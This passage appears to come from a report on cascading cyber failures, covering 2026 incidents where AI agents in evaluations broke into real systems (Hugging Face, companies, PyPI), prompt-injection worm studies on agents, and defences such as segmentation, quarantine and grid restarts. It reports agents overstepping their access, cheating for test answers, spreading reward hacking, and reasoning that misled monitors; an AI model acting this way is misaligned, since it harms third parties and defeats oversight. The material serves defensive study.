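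SecurityBrief US reports that the agents then inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. One model used stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities together to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents broke in on 11 July and reached the database with the solutions, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production systems.

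Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out after two days, without knowing whose they were. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side first, and the company later conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Before the escape, OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory as an improvised message board.

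Faster patching would not have closed the zero-days. Willison (2026) notes that a later Artifactory release credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Monitoring ended the intrusion, as it had at T-Mobile.

The damage could have spread much further, because many developers download models from Hugging Face. An altered model could have reached them as NotPetya reached M.E.Doc's users, through a routine download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. As far as anyone knows, the agents were only trying to get the test answers, so we can't tell from this case whether they could have altered a public model. ThaiCERT reports that the agents also entered customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services.

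### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three intrusions within two days. The company found a fourth in August. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

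All four intrusions began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents therefore didn't have to break out to reach the internet.

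In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so it attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

An internal research model also failed to reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application through an exposed debugging page and other well-known weaknesses. It stopped after identifying the system as real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

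The claim about weak security fits the first three incidents well. Anthropic says the agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped them.

Detection was poor. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The fourth happened in January and went unnoticed until August. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The agents had not tried to hide, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

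### The package that reached 15 real systems

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that came closest to a cascade. During its exercise, it found a document with instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, Python's public package library. No such package existed. The agent reasoned that if it published a malicious one under that name, the company's machines would install it.

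To publish on PyPI, the agent needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but failed. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and uploaded the package.

The company was fictional, but 15 real systems downloaded the package and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the security company's database. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour.

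The agent had no prior information that the security company existed, and the company was exposed even though it checks for malware. A machine used to run suspicious code should not hold credentials for any other system. If the company had followed that rule, the agent could not have gone from the scanner to the database.

The package did not copy itself, so it had no way to cause an outbreak. But suppose it had stolen publishing keys and spread as Shai-Hulud did, and that one in 500 of the machines that installed it held a usable key. Then

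$$R = 15 \times 0.002 = 0.03$$

At 15 installations an hour, the package would have needed about 33 hours online to bring $R$ to 1, so PyPI's quick removal would almost certainly have prevented an outbreak. But this package was new, nobody depended on it, and some of the systems that ran it were automatic scanners. A malicious version of a popular package might reach 500 machines within minutes, in which case removing it after an hour would be too late.

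Anthropic has changed its explanation of why the agent did this. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

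For the September assessment, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, then reran the model from that point. It kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

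The biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. An outside network owner can't read the agent's reasoning and has to judge the agent by its actions.

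### Other accidental intrusions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on live systems in a separate incident, during testing by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. AISI says that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, but that no harm resulted. As with PyPI, the code could have reached strangers who trusted the project.

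Less is public about the other cases. Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, as Axios reports, and Google has confirmed that its Gemini model got into real companies' systems during tests. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. In a cascade, a three-month delay would leave the owners of dependent systems no chance to protect themselves.

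### Text that copies itself between agents

An agent can also spread a failure without breaking into anything. A language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and messages from other people as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to obey. In a prompt injection, someone plants text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction.

The planted text can contain instructions for the agent to save a copy in its own standing instructions, which it rereads whenever it restarts, and to send a copy to every agent it exchanges messages with. Any agent that follows these instructions becomes a carrier too. The result is a worm that spreads without exploiting a flaw in the operating system, unlike the Toronto worm, which had to find a weakness in each machine.

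Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent, which has more than 40,000 active installations. In an isolated testbed, they delivered the text through a web page, a direct message or an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. They ran every combination of these three routes, three harmful tasks and five AI models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the text on.

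The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% with the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, to 84% with the most compliant, MiniMax-M2.5. The worm succeeded most often through add-ons, at 82%, so the marketplace is a weak point, much as npm was in the Shai-Hulud attack. With DeepSeek-V3.2, retrying raised the success rate from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three attempts.

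The team also followed 90 chains of infection, each for up to five steps from one agent to the next. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 steps, compared with 3.0 for those that used direct messages. Each agent reworded the message before sending it on, and it became vaguer and less commanding along the way.

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. These figures come from a model with even mixing, and nobody has observed such an outbreak. The model assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per round and that owners clean a fixed share of infected agents per round. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again, so the outbreak settles at the level where new infections balance the cleaning. In the notation used for earlier worms, this means $K a (1-a) = \mu a$, and since $R = K/\mu$,

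$$a = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, $R$ is between 21 and 32, depending on the AI model, and at least 95% of agents stay infected. If they clean half per round, $R$ falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and 37% to 58% of agents stay infected. But if each agent contacts only one other per round, cleaning half of the infected agents each round ends the outbreak.

The number of contacts is the weakest part of the projection. Five contacts per round is an assumption, and an assistant that talks only to its owner has no other agents to infect. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread in practice, because people would notice some of the strange messages and agents would be distracted by other conversation. The projection may be too low in one respect, because it uses the 63% success rate, which counts an agent only if it carries out the harmful task. An agent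 can spread the text without doing so, and about 73% of agents passed it on, averaged over the five models.

OpenClaw already has a sandbox setting, and this worm never succeeded when it was on. The sandbox confines the agent's tools to a sealed container and discards any changes at the end of the session, so the planted text disappears. Blocking dangerous commands prevented the harmful tasks, but 70% of agents still passed the text on. Adding written warnings to the agent's instructions cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% at best.

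The team checked 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published online, and none had the sandbox switched on. Of 36 backups of configurations that people had actually used, 29 required a login. The owners of those 29 had evidently thought about security, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives as a message the agent is allowed to read. Published files may not be typical of private ones. Still, this is a familiar kind of weak security, because sandboxing was an effective precaution that was already available and none of these owners had used it.

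In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source agent programs, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. In each program, a single message led to a chain of three infections without further human action. When the agents ran their scheduled task checks, they reread the planted text and sent it on. Another three-step chain spread from one program to another. A low-privilege agent also got a more powerful agent to run commands by sending it a message.

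Using different programs gave no protection in this test, because the worm doesn't depend on a particular program's code. Zhang and colleagues' worm also worked on a separate program, Hermes Agent, after they adapted it, succeeding in 57% of 60 trials. Using different AI models may help more, given how much their resistance varied. Zha and Wang tested only two models, and both complied every time. They also write that a whole group of agents could be compromised within minutes, but they inferred this from how often agents wake up and did not measure it.

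One proposed defence is to take away an agent's riskiest powers, such as messaging other agents, after it has read untrusted text. Combined with a rule against rereading suspect files, this provably breaks the chain of infection, provided that software checks every relevant read and action. The defence makes an agent that handles email less convenient to use, because the agent reads untrusted text all day and would often lose those powers.

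Bad behaviour can also spread without planted text. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate cheat without being punished.

### AI inside infrastructure operations

Operators are also adding AI to the systems that control power, transport and communications. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with attacks ever since.

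There is little field evidence on whether AI in these roles causes cascades. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and infrastructure security. Only 23 dealt with failures that spread between systems, and the review calls the evidence sparse. Its search ended in January 2026, before most of this year's accidents became known. The rest of this section is therefore mostly reasoning about mechanisms.

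The simplest mechanism is a shared model. If many operators rely on the same AI model, a bad update, an outage or a manipulated data source can affect all of them at once, which is a common-cause failure. Even a modest error becomes more serious when everyone makes it. Suppose 20 equally large regions of a power grid each forecast their own demand, with a typical error of 5%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the whole grid is

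$$\frac{5\%}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 1.1\%$$

If all 20 use the same model and it errs in the same direction everywhere, the error for the whole grid stays at 5%. On a grid with 40,000 megawatts of demand, that could mean a shortfall of 2,000 megawatts, compared with about 450 if the errors were independent. Spare plants might cover 450 megawatts but not 2,000. Sharing a model could therefore increase the risk of a large shortage even if that model is the most accurate one available.

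Thapa and colleagues use a hypothetical grid operator to illustrate how an attacker might exploit this. The operator's AI assistant draws on manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker who never touches the grid's controls alters one of those documents, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired employee accepts the recommendation, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software reuses the same false information.

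Protective systems can also make a disturbance worse, as the automatic disconnection of generators did in Iberia. Thapa and colleagues warn that several AI systems protecting the same network could reinforce one another's reactions in a similar way. In a simple model, $m$ systems each see a deviation $x$ from the correct voltage, and each tries to remove a share $g$ of it without allowing for the others. The next deviation is

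$$x_{\text{next}} = (1 - m g)\,x$$

One system that corrects 80% of the error leaves 20%, and the voltage soon settles. Three such systems acting at once correct 240% of the error, which multiplies it by $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$ each time. A voltage that is 10 volts too high becomes 14 too low, then almost 20 too high, and the swings grow until something disconnects. This can happen even though each system would have passed a test on its own. Engineers can tune ordinary controllers to work together, but this is harder when the systems come from different suppliers and nobody can fully predict how they will respond.

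Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems handle the kinds of variation they were trained on, but a cascade often creates conditions outside that range. An AI system may therefore perform well for years and then fail in an emergency, when operators need it most. Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting what the system may do without human approval.

If an AI system changes a setting every two seconds and an operator needs five minutes to notice and understand a problem, the system makes 150 changes before anyone intervenes. Requiring human approval for every change would slow the system enough to remove most of the benefit of automation, and operators who see mostly good recommendations may start approving them out of habit. It seems better to let the system act quickly within limits enforced by a separate device, such as a relief valve, and to require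 approval for anything beyond them.

In the accidents of 2026, Anthropic's agents worked for many hours at a time, and the intrusions then went unnoticed for months. A person would have had time to step in, which suggests that speed is not yet the main problem. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the long delays in noticing these intrusions support the concern.

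Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator can't restore power without an AI service, and the service's data centre needs power from that grid, each has to wait for the other. Backup generators can break the deadlock while their fuel lasts. So can staff who can do the work by hand, as staff did at the waterworks in July, but Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually.

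## Stopping an attack that is spreading, and restoring service

Once a worm, an AI agent or a human intruder is inside a network, the damage depends largely on how many machines it can reach before somebody cuts it off. In the spread number $R = n \times v$, this is $n$. In the earlier example, each copy of the adaptive worm reached 20 machines and could exploit 40% of them, so $R$ was 8. If the defenders cut each copy's reach to two machines,

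$$R = 2 \times 0.40 = 0.8$$

and the outbreak dies out. Unlike patching, limiting reach works even against flaws that nobody has discovered.

### Reducing what an intruder can reach

The simplest step is to take systems off the open internet. Owners close unused connections, switch off services they don't need, and put a gateway in front of equipment that engineers need to reach remotely. Outsiders then can't connect directly to the equipment, even if it has flaws.

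Hardening systems is the measure with the best evidence behind it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of real organisations and finds that exposure was the best predictor of incidents, followed by patching speed. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure for the next-best measure was 2.92.

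These are correlations, and careful organisations tend to do many things well at once. For example, 69% of organisations that required a second login factor paid a ransom, against 81% of the others, although a second login factor does nothing to restore encrypted files. Some exposure is also unavoidable. Among web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding tens of security indicators explained a further 3%.

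Segmentation limits how far an intruder can spread after getting in. In an undivided network of 21 machines, each machine can reach the other 20. If the owner splits them into seven groups of three, each machine can reach only the other two in its group. But in practice the groups usually share some services. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, lists login servers, storage, backups and name lookup among the services that industrial networks often share with office networks. A worm that takes over a shared login server can reach all seven groups.

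Many companies divide their networks with virtual LANs, which are settings in shared switches. The agency calls such controls minimally effective and accepts them only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who controls the switches can undo them. Full physical separation means the office and plant networks share no switches, routers or computers, and nobody can control the plant's backup generators from the office.

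There is much less field evidence on segmentation than on exposure. Most of the studies in the review scanned organisations from outside, which can't show how they divide their internal networks. The case for segmentation therefore rests mainly on models and on incidents such as NotPetya.

Under "zero trust", a system checks every request for access, even from inside the company's network. It checks who is asking, from which device, and whether that person may use that service. A hijacked desktop then has only its user's permissions, so $n$ is the number of machines that user is allowed to reach. If the user is an administrator with access to everything, zero trust barely lowers $n$. Old industrial controllers can't perform the checks and need a gateway to do so for them. The system that does the checking is also a new shared dependency, and if it fails, nobody can log in.

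The best measurements concern one component, the second login factor. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Yet when Marsh compared eleven measures across whole organisations, the second factor was linked to the smallest reduction in claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* suggests that some of the benefit disappears when a company requires a second factor unevenly, since an attacker needs only one account without it.

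Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login is useful. When a support technician logs in remotely to an employee's Windows computer, the computer may keep a scrambled copy of the technician's password in memory. An intruder can often use that copy to log in to other machines without learning the password. If the credential expires after an hour, an AI worm that needs many hours per machine will usually be too late to use it, but a fast human intruder can still use it in time. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine to another. Expiry also fails when an intruder stays on a machine that renews its credentials automatically, or finds an old service account whose password nobody has changed.

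Industrial plants can use a one-way link, or data diode. Typically, the plant's side has a light source and the office's side has only a sensor, so readings can leave the plant but no command can come back through the link. However, many programs expect a reply to each message, and the Australian agency warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by blocking these replies. A diode also doesn't protect a plant from a forgotten modem or an infected USB stick, and engineers need another route to send in updates.

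### How fast a quarantine has to work

None of these measures is complete, so defenders also need to isolate infected machines quickly. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly and how widely that has to happen. They used the 360,000 machines vulnerable to Code Red and a rate of 10 scans a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, at most 1% of those machines were infected after 24 hours.

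They compared blacklisting, where everyone ignores traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, where everyone blocks messages that match the worm's code. Blacklisting worked if the defence reacted to each infection within 20 minutes, and filtering worked if it reacted within two hours.

The 20-minute limit agrees with the threshold of 11,930 scans that Sellke and colleagues calculated for Code Red, since a machine making 10 scans a second reaches that number in about 20 minutes. Filtering allows more time because one description of the worm blocks every copy at once, including those on machines nobody has identified yet.

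Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 scans a second, blacklisting has to work within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 scans a second, even filtering has to start within two minutes.

Those figures assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues let only some networks filter, the choice of networks mattered more than the number. With a reaction time of two hours, Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day when 75% of customer networks had filtering at their edge. It infected less than 5% when the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried.

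Even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18% when a worm scanned 100 times a second, however quickly they reacted. Their networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines, but the worm kept spreading over the rest. A company that monitors nearly all of its machines has a similar problem if a worm can keep attacking from the ones the company has forgotten.

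Filtering relies on the worm's messages looking alike, so a filter may have little to match if an AI worm writes a new attack for each machine. Moore and colleagues noted that when every copy looks different, filtering works no better than blacklisting. Defenders then have to isolate each infected machine before it infects, on average, one other.

On the other hand, defenders have more time. The worm built by Guan and colleagues added about three machines a day from the start. If the first copy caused all the early infections, it infected one machine every eight hours, so isolating each machine within eight hours would have kept $R$ below 1. This is a rough estimate from one small network, and a faster model would shorten the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the longest chains of infection had seven generations in seven days,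 which also suggests a pace of hours to days.

Even eight hours is useful only if somebody is watching. Removing one copy doesn't stop the others, because they run independently and keep retrying difficult targets. Copies on weaker machines may depend on machines with powerful graphics processors to run the AI model, so it makes sense to isolate those powerful machines first.

### Machines that warn each other

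People can't react within two minutes, so a defence against fast worms has to be automatic. An automatic defence that trusts every warning is dangerous because an attacker can send false ones. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) solved this by using warnings that the recipient can test.

In their system, some machines act as detectors. A detector runs a modified version of a program and tracks all data that arrives from the network. If that data is about to take control of the program, the detector stops it, looks up which messages caused the problem, and sends those messages to other machines in an alert. Each recipient replays the messages against a sealed-off copy of its own software. If the attack works there, that proves the machine is vulnerable, no matter who sent the alert. The machine then writes a filter that blocks the attack.

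For Slammer, generating an alert took 18 milliseconds, checking it took 10, and writing the filter took 24. For Code Red, generating the alert and writing the filter took a few seconds each. Costa and colleagues also simulated a network of 500,000 machines. If one in 1,000 vulnerable machines was a detector, Slammer infected fewer than 5% of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. The alert reached nearly every machine about 2.5 seconds after the worm hit a detector.

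Vigilante lowers $v$, because every alert removes one weakness. This works well against a worm with a single exploit, but it barely slows one that can use 13, like the worm in the earlier example. Vigilante also cannot detect a worm that logs in with a default password, because no program has malfunctioned.

*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each device check the few others near it for malware or vulnerabilities, then cut off any affected neighbour or break in and patch it. The paper calls this an "antibotty" network, from *antibody* and *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines. The proposal is for devices whose owners never update them. Local devices should reach a vulnerable machine before a distant attacker does, because they have far fewer machines to check. They lose this advantage once a worm is inside the neighbourhood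 and also attacks nearby machines first, as Code Red II did.

The paper treats the idea as a thought experiment and points out its dangers. A device may not be able to distinguish a light bulb from a pacemaker, and attackers could hijack the defence itself or learn new exploits from its alerts. After seeing what Mythos Preview could do, Madhavapeddy wrote *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (2026), which calls for work on the idea to start. According to an update to the post, the maintainer of a popular program wanted to patch millions of other people's devices, but a lawyer advised that this would be illegal.

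In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia's traffic overloaded networks, including the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

### When the defence causes the outage

Any automatic defence can make the same kind of mistake. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook a vital Windows file for malware and quarantined it. Windows XP computers in hospitals, police departments and companies kept restarting or lost their network connection. An attacker can also trigger a defence on purpose, for example by entering wrong passwords until a system locks out its real users.

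Whether to block automatically depends on what the machine does. Let $C$ be the cost of isolating a healthy machine, $D$ the damage if a real intrusion continues, and $p$ the probability that the alert is correct. If isolation prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a real intrusion would cost $1 million and disconnecting an office desktop by mistake would cost $500. The owner should disconnect the desktop after an alert even if only one alert in 2,000 is correct. If the machine runs a hospital's records and disconnecting it by mistake would cost $200,000, the owner should do so only if at least one alert in six is correct. A single rule for the whole network will therefore disconnect desktops too rarely or the hospital's records too often.

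An owner's precautions can also cause most of the damage. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office computers in 2021, the company shut down its entire 8,850-kilometre pipeline, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The company might have avoided some of this disruption if it had been able to disconnect its pipeline controls from the office network and keep operating.

AI monitoring faces the same trade-off. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI defenders that can request only actions on a fixed list, while ordinary software rejects everything else. In 18 trials of a simulated attack on a small company network, the defenders blocked the attack 13 times. In four trials the software rejected their reports as badly formed, and in one they decided to do nothing. The restrictions reduce the risk of a harmful action, but a rejected report leaves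 the attacker free to continue. Since every trial contained an attack, the test doesn't show how often these agents would block legitimate traffic.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI attackers against AI defenders in hacking contests. Defenders succeeded in 23.9% of cases if they had to keep the service running, and in 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. By either standard, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers'. Defenders look much stronger in tests that ignore whether the service stays up, but keeping it running is what matters most for a hospital or a waterworks.

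### Hutchins's case against fighting AI with AI

Security companies often say that only AI can respond quickly enough to AI attacks. "There's no way human-powered response is going to keep up," the head of one such company told CRN in *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*. In September 2026 Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who had registered the domain that worked as WannaCry's off switch, argued against this claim in *Machine Speed is a lie*, on his blog MalwareTech.

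Hutchins points out that fast automated attacks are decades old and that a language model is much slower than an ordinary worm. He thinks few criminals use generative AI, because they can buy better tools and already succeed without it. CrowdStrike's figures show that attackers have been getting faster since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, at moving from the first machine they compromise to the next. In the fastest case in 2025, this took 27 seconds.

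His strongest argument is that defenders lose time between detecting an intruder and acting. Software often detects the intruder promptly, but then an analyst has to review the alert, somebody has to declare an incident, and other departments have to discuss what to disconnect, which can take days. An AI that reads the alert instantly makes no difference if the intruder needs 29 minutes and the company still needs 30 to act.

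Hutchins would instead have ordinary software isolate the machine and lock the account as soon as it detects behavior that is almost never innocent, such as a program copying passwords from memory. Most security products can already do this. An isolated computer is easy to reconnect, but "you can't un-ransom a network," he writes. He would also give every machine a different administrator password and keep credentials where an intruder on the machine can't read them.

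*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on another security blog, flyingpenguin, accepts Hutchins's advice but disputes his evidence. Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's timings but dismisses its report of an 89% rise in attacks by groups using AI. His claim that criminals rarely use AI rests on private experience that readers can't check. The reply also describes an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies, mostly by typing very simple instructions.

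Later results have badly weakened Hutchins's argument about cost. He cites an AISI test in which Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in only three of ten attempts, and estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire people instead. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later test on the same network succeeded in six of ten attempts. By December an open-weight model could take over a simulated company network for about $42.

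But easier attacks strengthen his main recommendation, because a company doesn't have time to hold a meeting about each intruder if many more get in. He is less convincing when he treats AI as a distraction for defenders, because it can help them before an attack. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its research platform for mistakes, and found a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, which is the sort of weakness that makes $n$ large.

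### Running without the network

Isolation protects a power plant or waterworks only if the facility can operate while isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still providing essential services. CISA launched an initiative with the same name in May 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and equipment suppliers will be unreliable and that intruders will already have some access (Cybersecurity Dive).

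Three months is a demanding target, since few organisations in the survey cited earlier could fully sustain manual operation for more than two days. An isolated plant's own controllers may keep working, so staff may not have to turn every valve by hand. But they do have to replace every automatic exchange with the outside, such as orders, fuel deliveries and instructions from the grid operator.

The Australian agency recommends disconnecting in stages. A power company might first block staff who work remotely, then remote access from its own offices, then all links between the office and the plant, and finally the links to other utilities. It should decide in advance what would trigger each stage and keep the plan on paper. It should also practise with all vital systems at once, because testing one system alone can miss how that system depends on the others.

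Keeping systems isolated for weeks creates new risks. Machines fall behind on patches, outside specialists can't see what is happening, and staff carry files in on USB sticks. The computers that check those sticks for malware may also be out of date.

### Rebuilding systems after an attack

If the intruder is already inside, the operator has to rebuild from copies of software and settings that the intruder could not reach. Intruders look for backups, as the one in the FortiGate case did, so at least one copy has to be offline. That copy also has to predate the intrusion. The Volt Typhoon intruders had access in Littleton for nearly a year, so a utility in that position might not be able to trust any backup from the past twelve months. A copy of each controller's program saved when engineers last inspected it would be safer.

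A single offline copy can be vital to restoring a network, as it was for the shipping company Maersk in 2017. The NotPetya worm destroyed nearly all of Maersk's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that store a Windows network's accounts and permissions. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. Maersk used that controller's data to rebuild the network, and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

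Backups are of little use if restoring from them depends on a system that is down. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises operators to check whether their recovery procedures rely on licensing servers or the business network. For example, a controller's software might not start until it has contacted the manufacturer over the internet.

Operators also need spare equipment nearby. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A utility can keep a few spare controllers at modest cost. Large power transformers are much harder to replace because they are expensive and often custom-built, and they can take more than a year to arrive.

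### Restarting a grid from nothing

A power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls, so most stations can't start when the whole grid is down. Operators therefore carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start on their own. These are typically hydroelectric plants, which need little power to open their gates, or gas turbines with a diesel generator. The first station sends power along a line to a second, which uses it to start. Operators then connect customers in small blocks, since a block that is too large slows the generators and can shut everything down again. This creates several small, separate grids, which operators enlarge and then join together.

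The Iberian blackout of April 2025 began at 12:33 Spanish time. According to ENTSO-E's timeline, a line from France was live again at 12:44 and the link from Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric plants began their own black starts. Portugal had no working neighbour to draw power from, and its two black-start stations failed at first, succeeding only at 16:11 and 17:26. Power from Spain reached Portugal at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, fifteen and a half hours after the collapse.

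Portuguese mobile masts with only two hours of battery power shut down before the country's first power station had started, and the rest ran out during the evening. Crews coordinating a restart by mobile phone would lose contact partway through. They need a radio or satellite system with its own long-lasting power supply at every site involved.

Restarting a grid after a cyberattack would probably take longer than it did in Iberia, where the equipment was intact, the operators could trust their control systems, and France and Morocco could send power within about half an hour. After an attack, engineers might have to check each substation's controllers before switching them on, and an intruder who still had access could trip the lines again. If an attack had also hit the neighbouring grids, Spain would have had to rely on its own black-start plants, as Portugal did for the first six hours.

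## Writing software with fewer exploitable flaws

Isolation, backups and spare parts help once an intruder has got in. Software developers can make break-ins rarer by leaving fewer flaws in their code, which lowers $v$, the share of machines an attacker can exploit, wherever the software runs. They can search for flaws and fix them, use languages or chips that rule out certain kinds of flaws, or prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

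### AI that finds flaws and writes patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. Seven teams entered systems built around language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

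They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The teams wrote 11 patches, all for the Java programs. The lack of C patches is a weakness for infrastructure, because the software in industrial controllers and network equipment is usually written in C.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but it counted any successful submission as a task, including one that only demonstrated a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total computing costs of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that a team patched. Even this compares well with a specialist's salary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in important real software while competing for bonus payments.

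Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is much larger. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to attack had alarmed people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 two versions earlier, when it used an older model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

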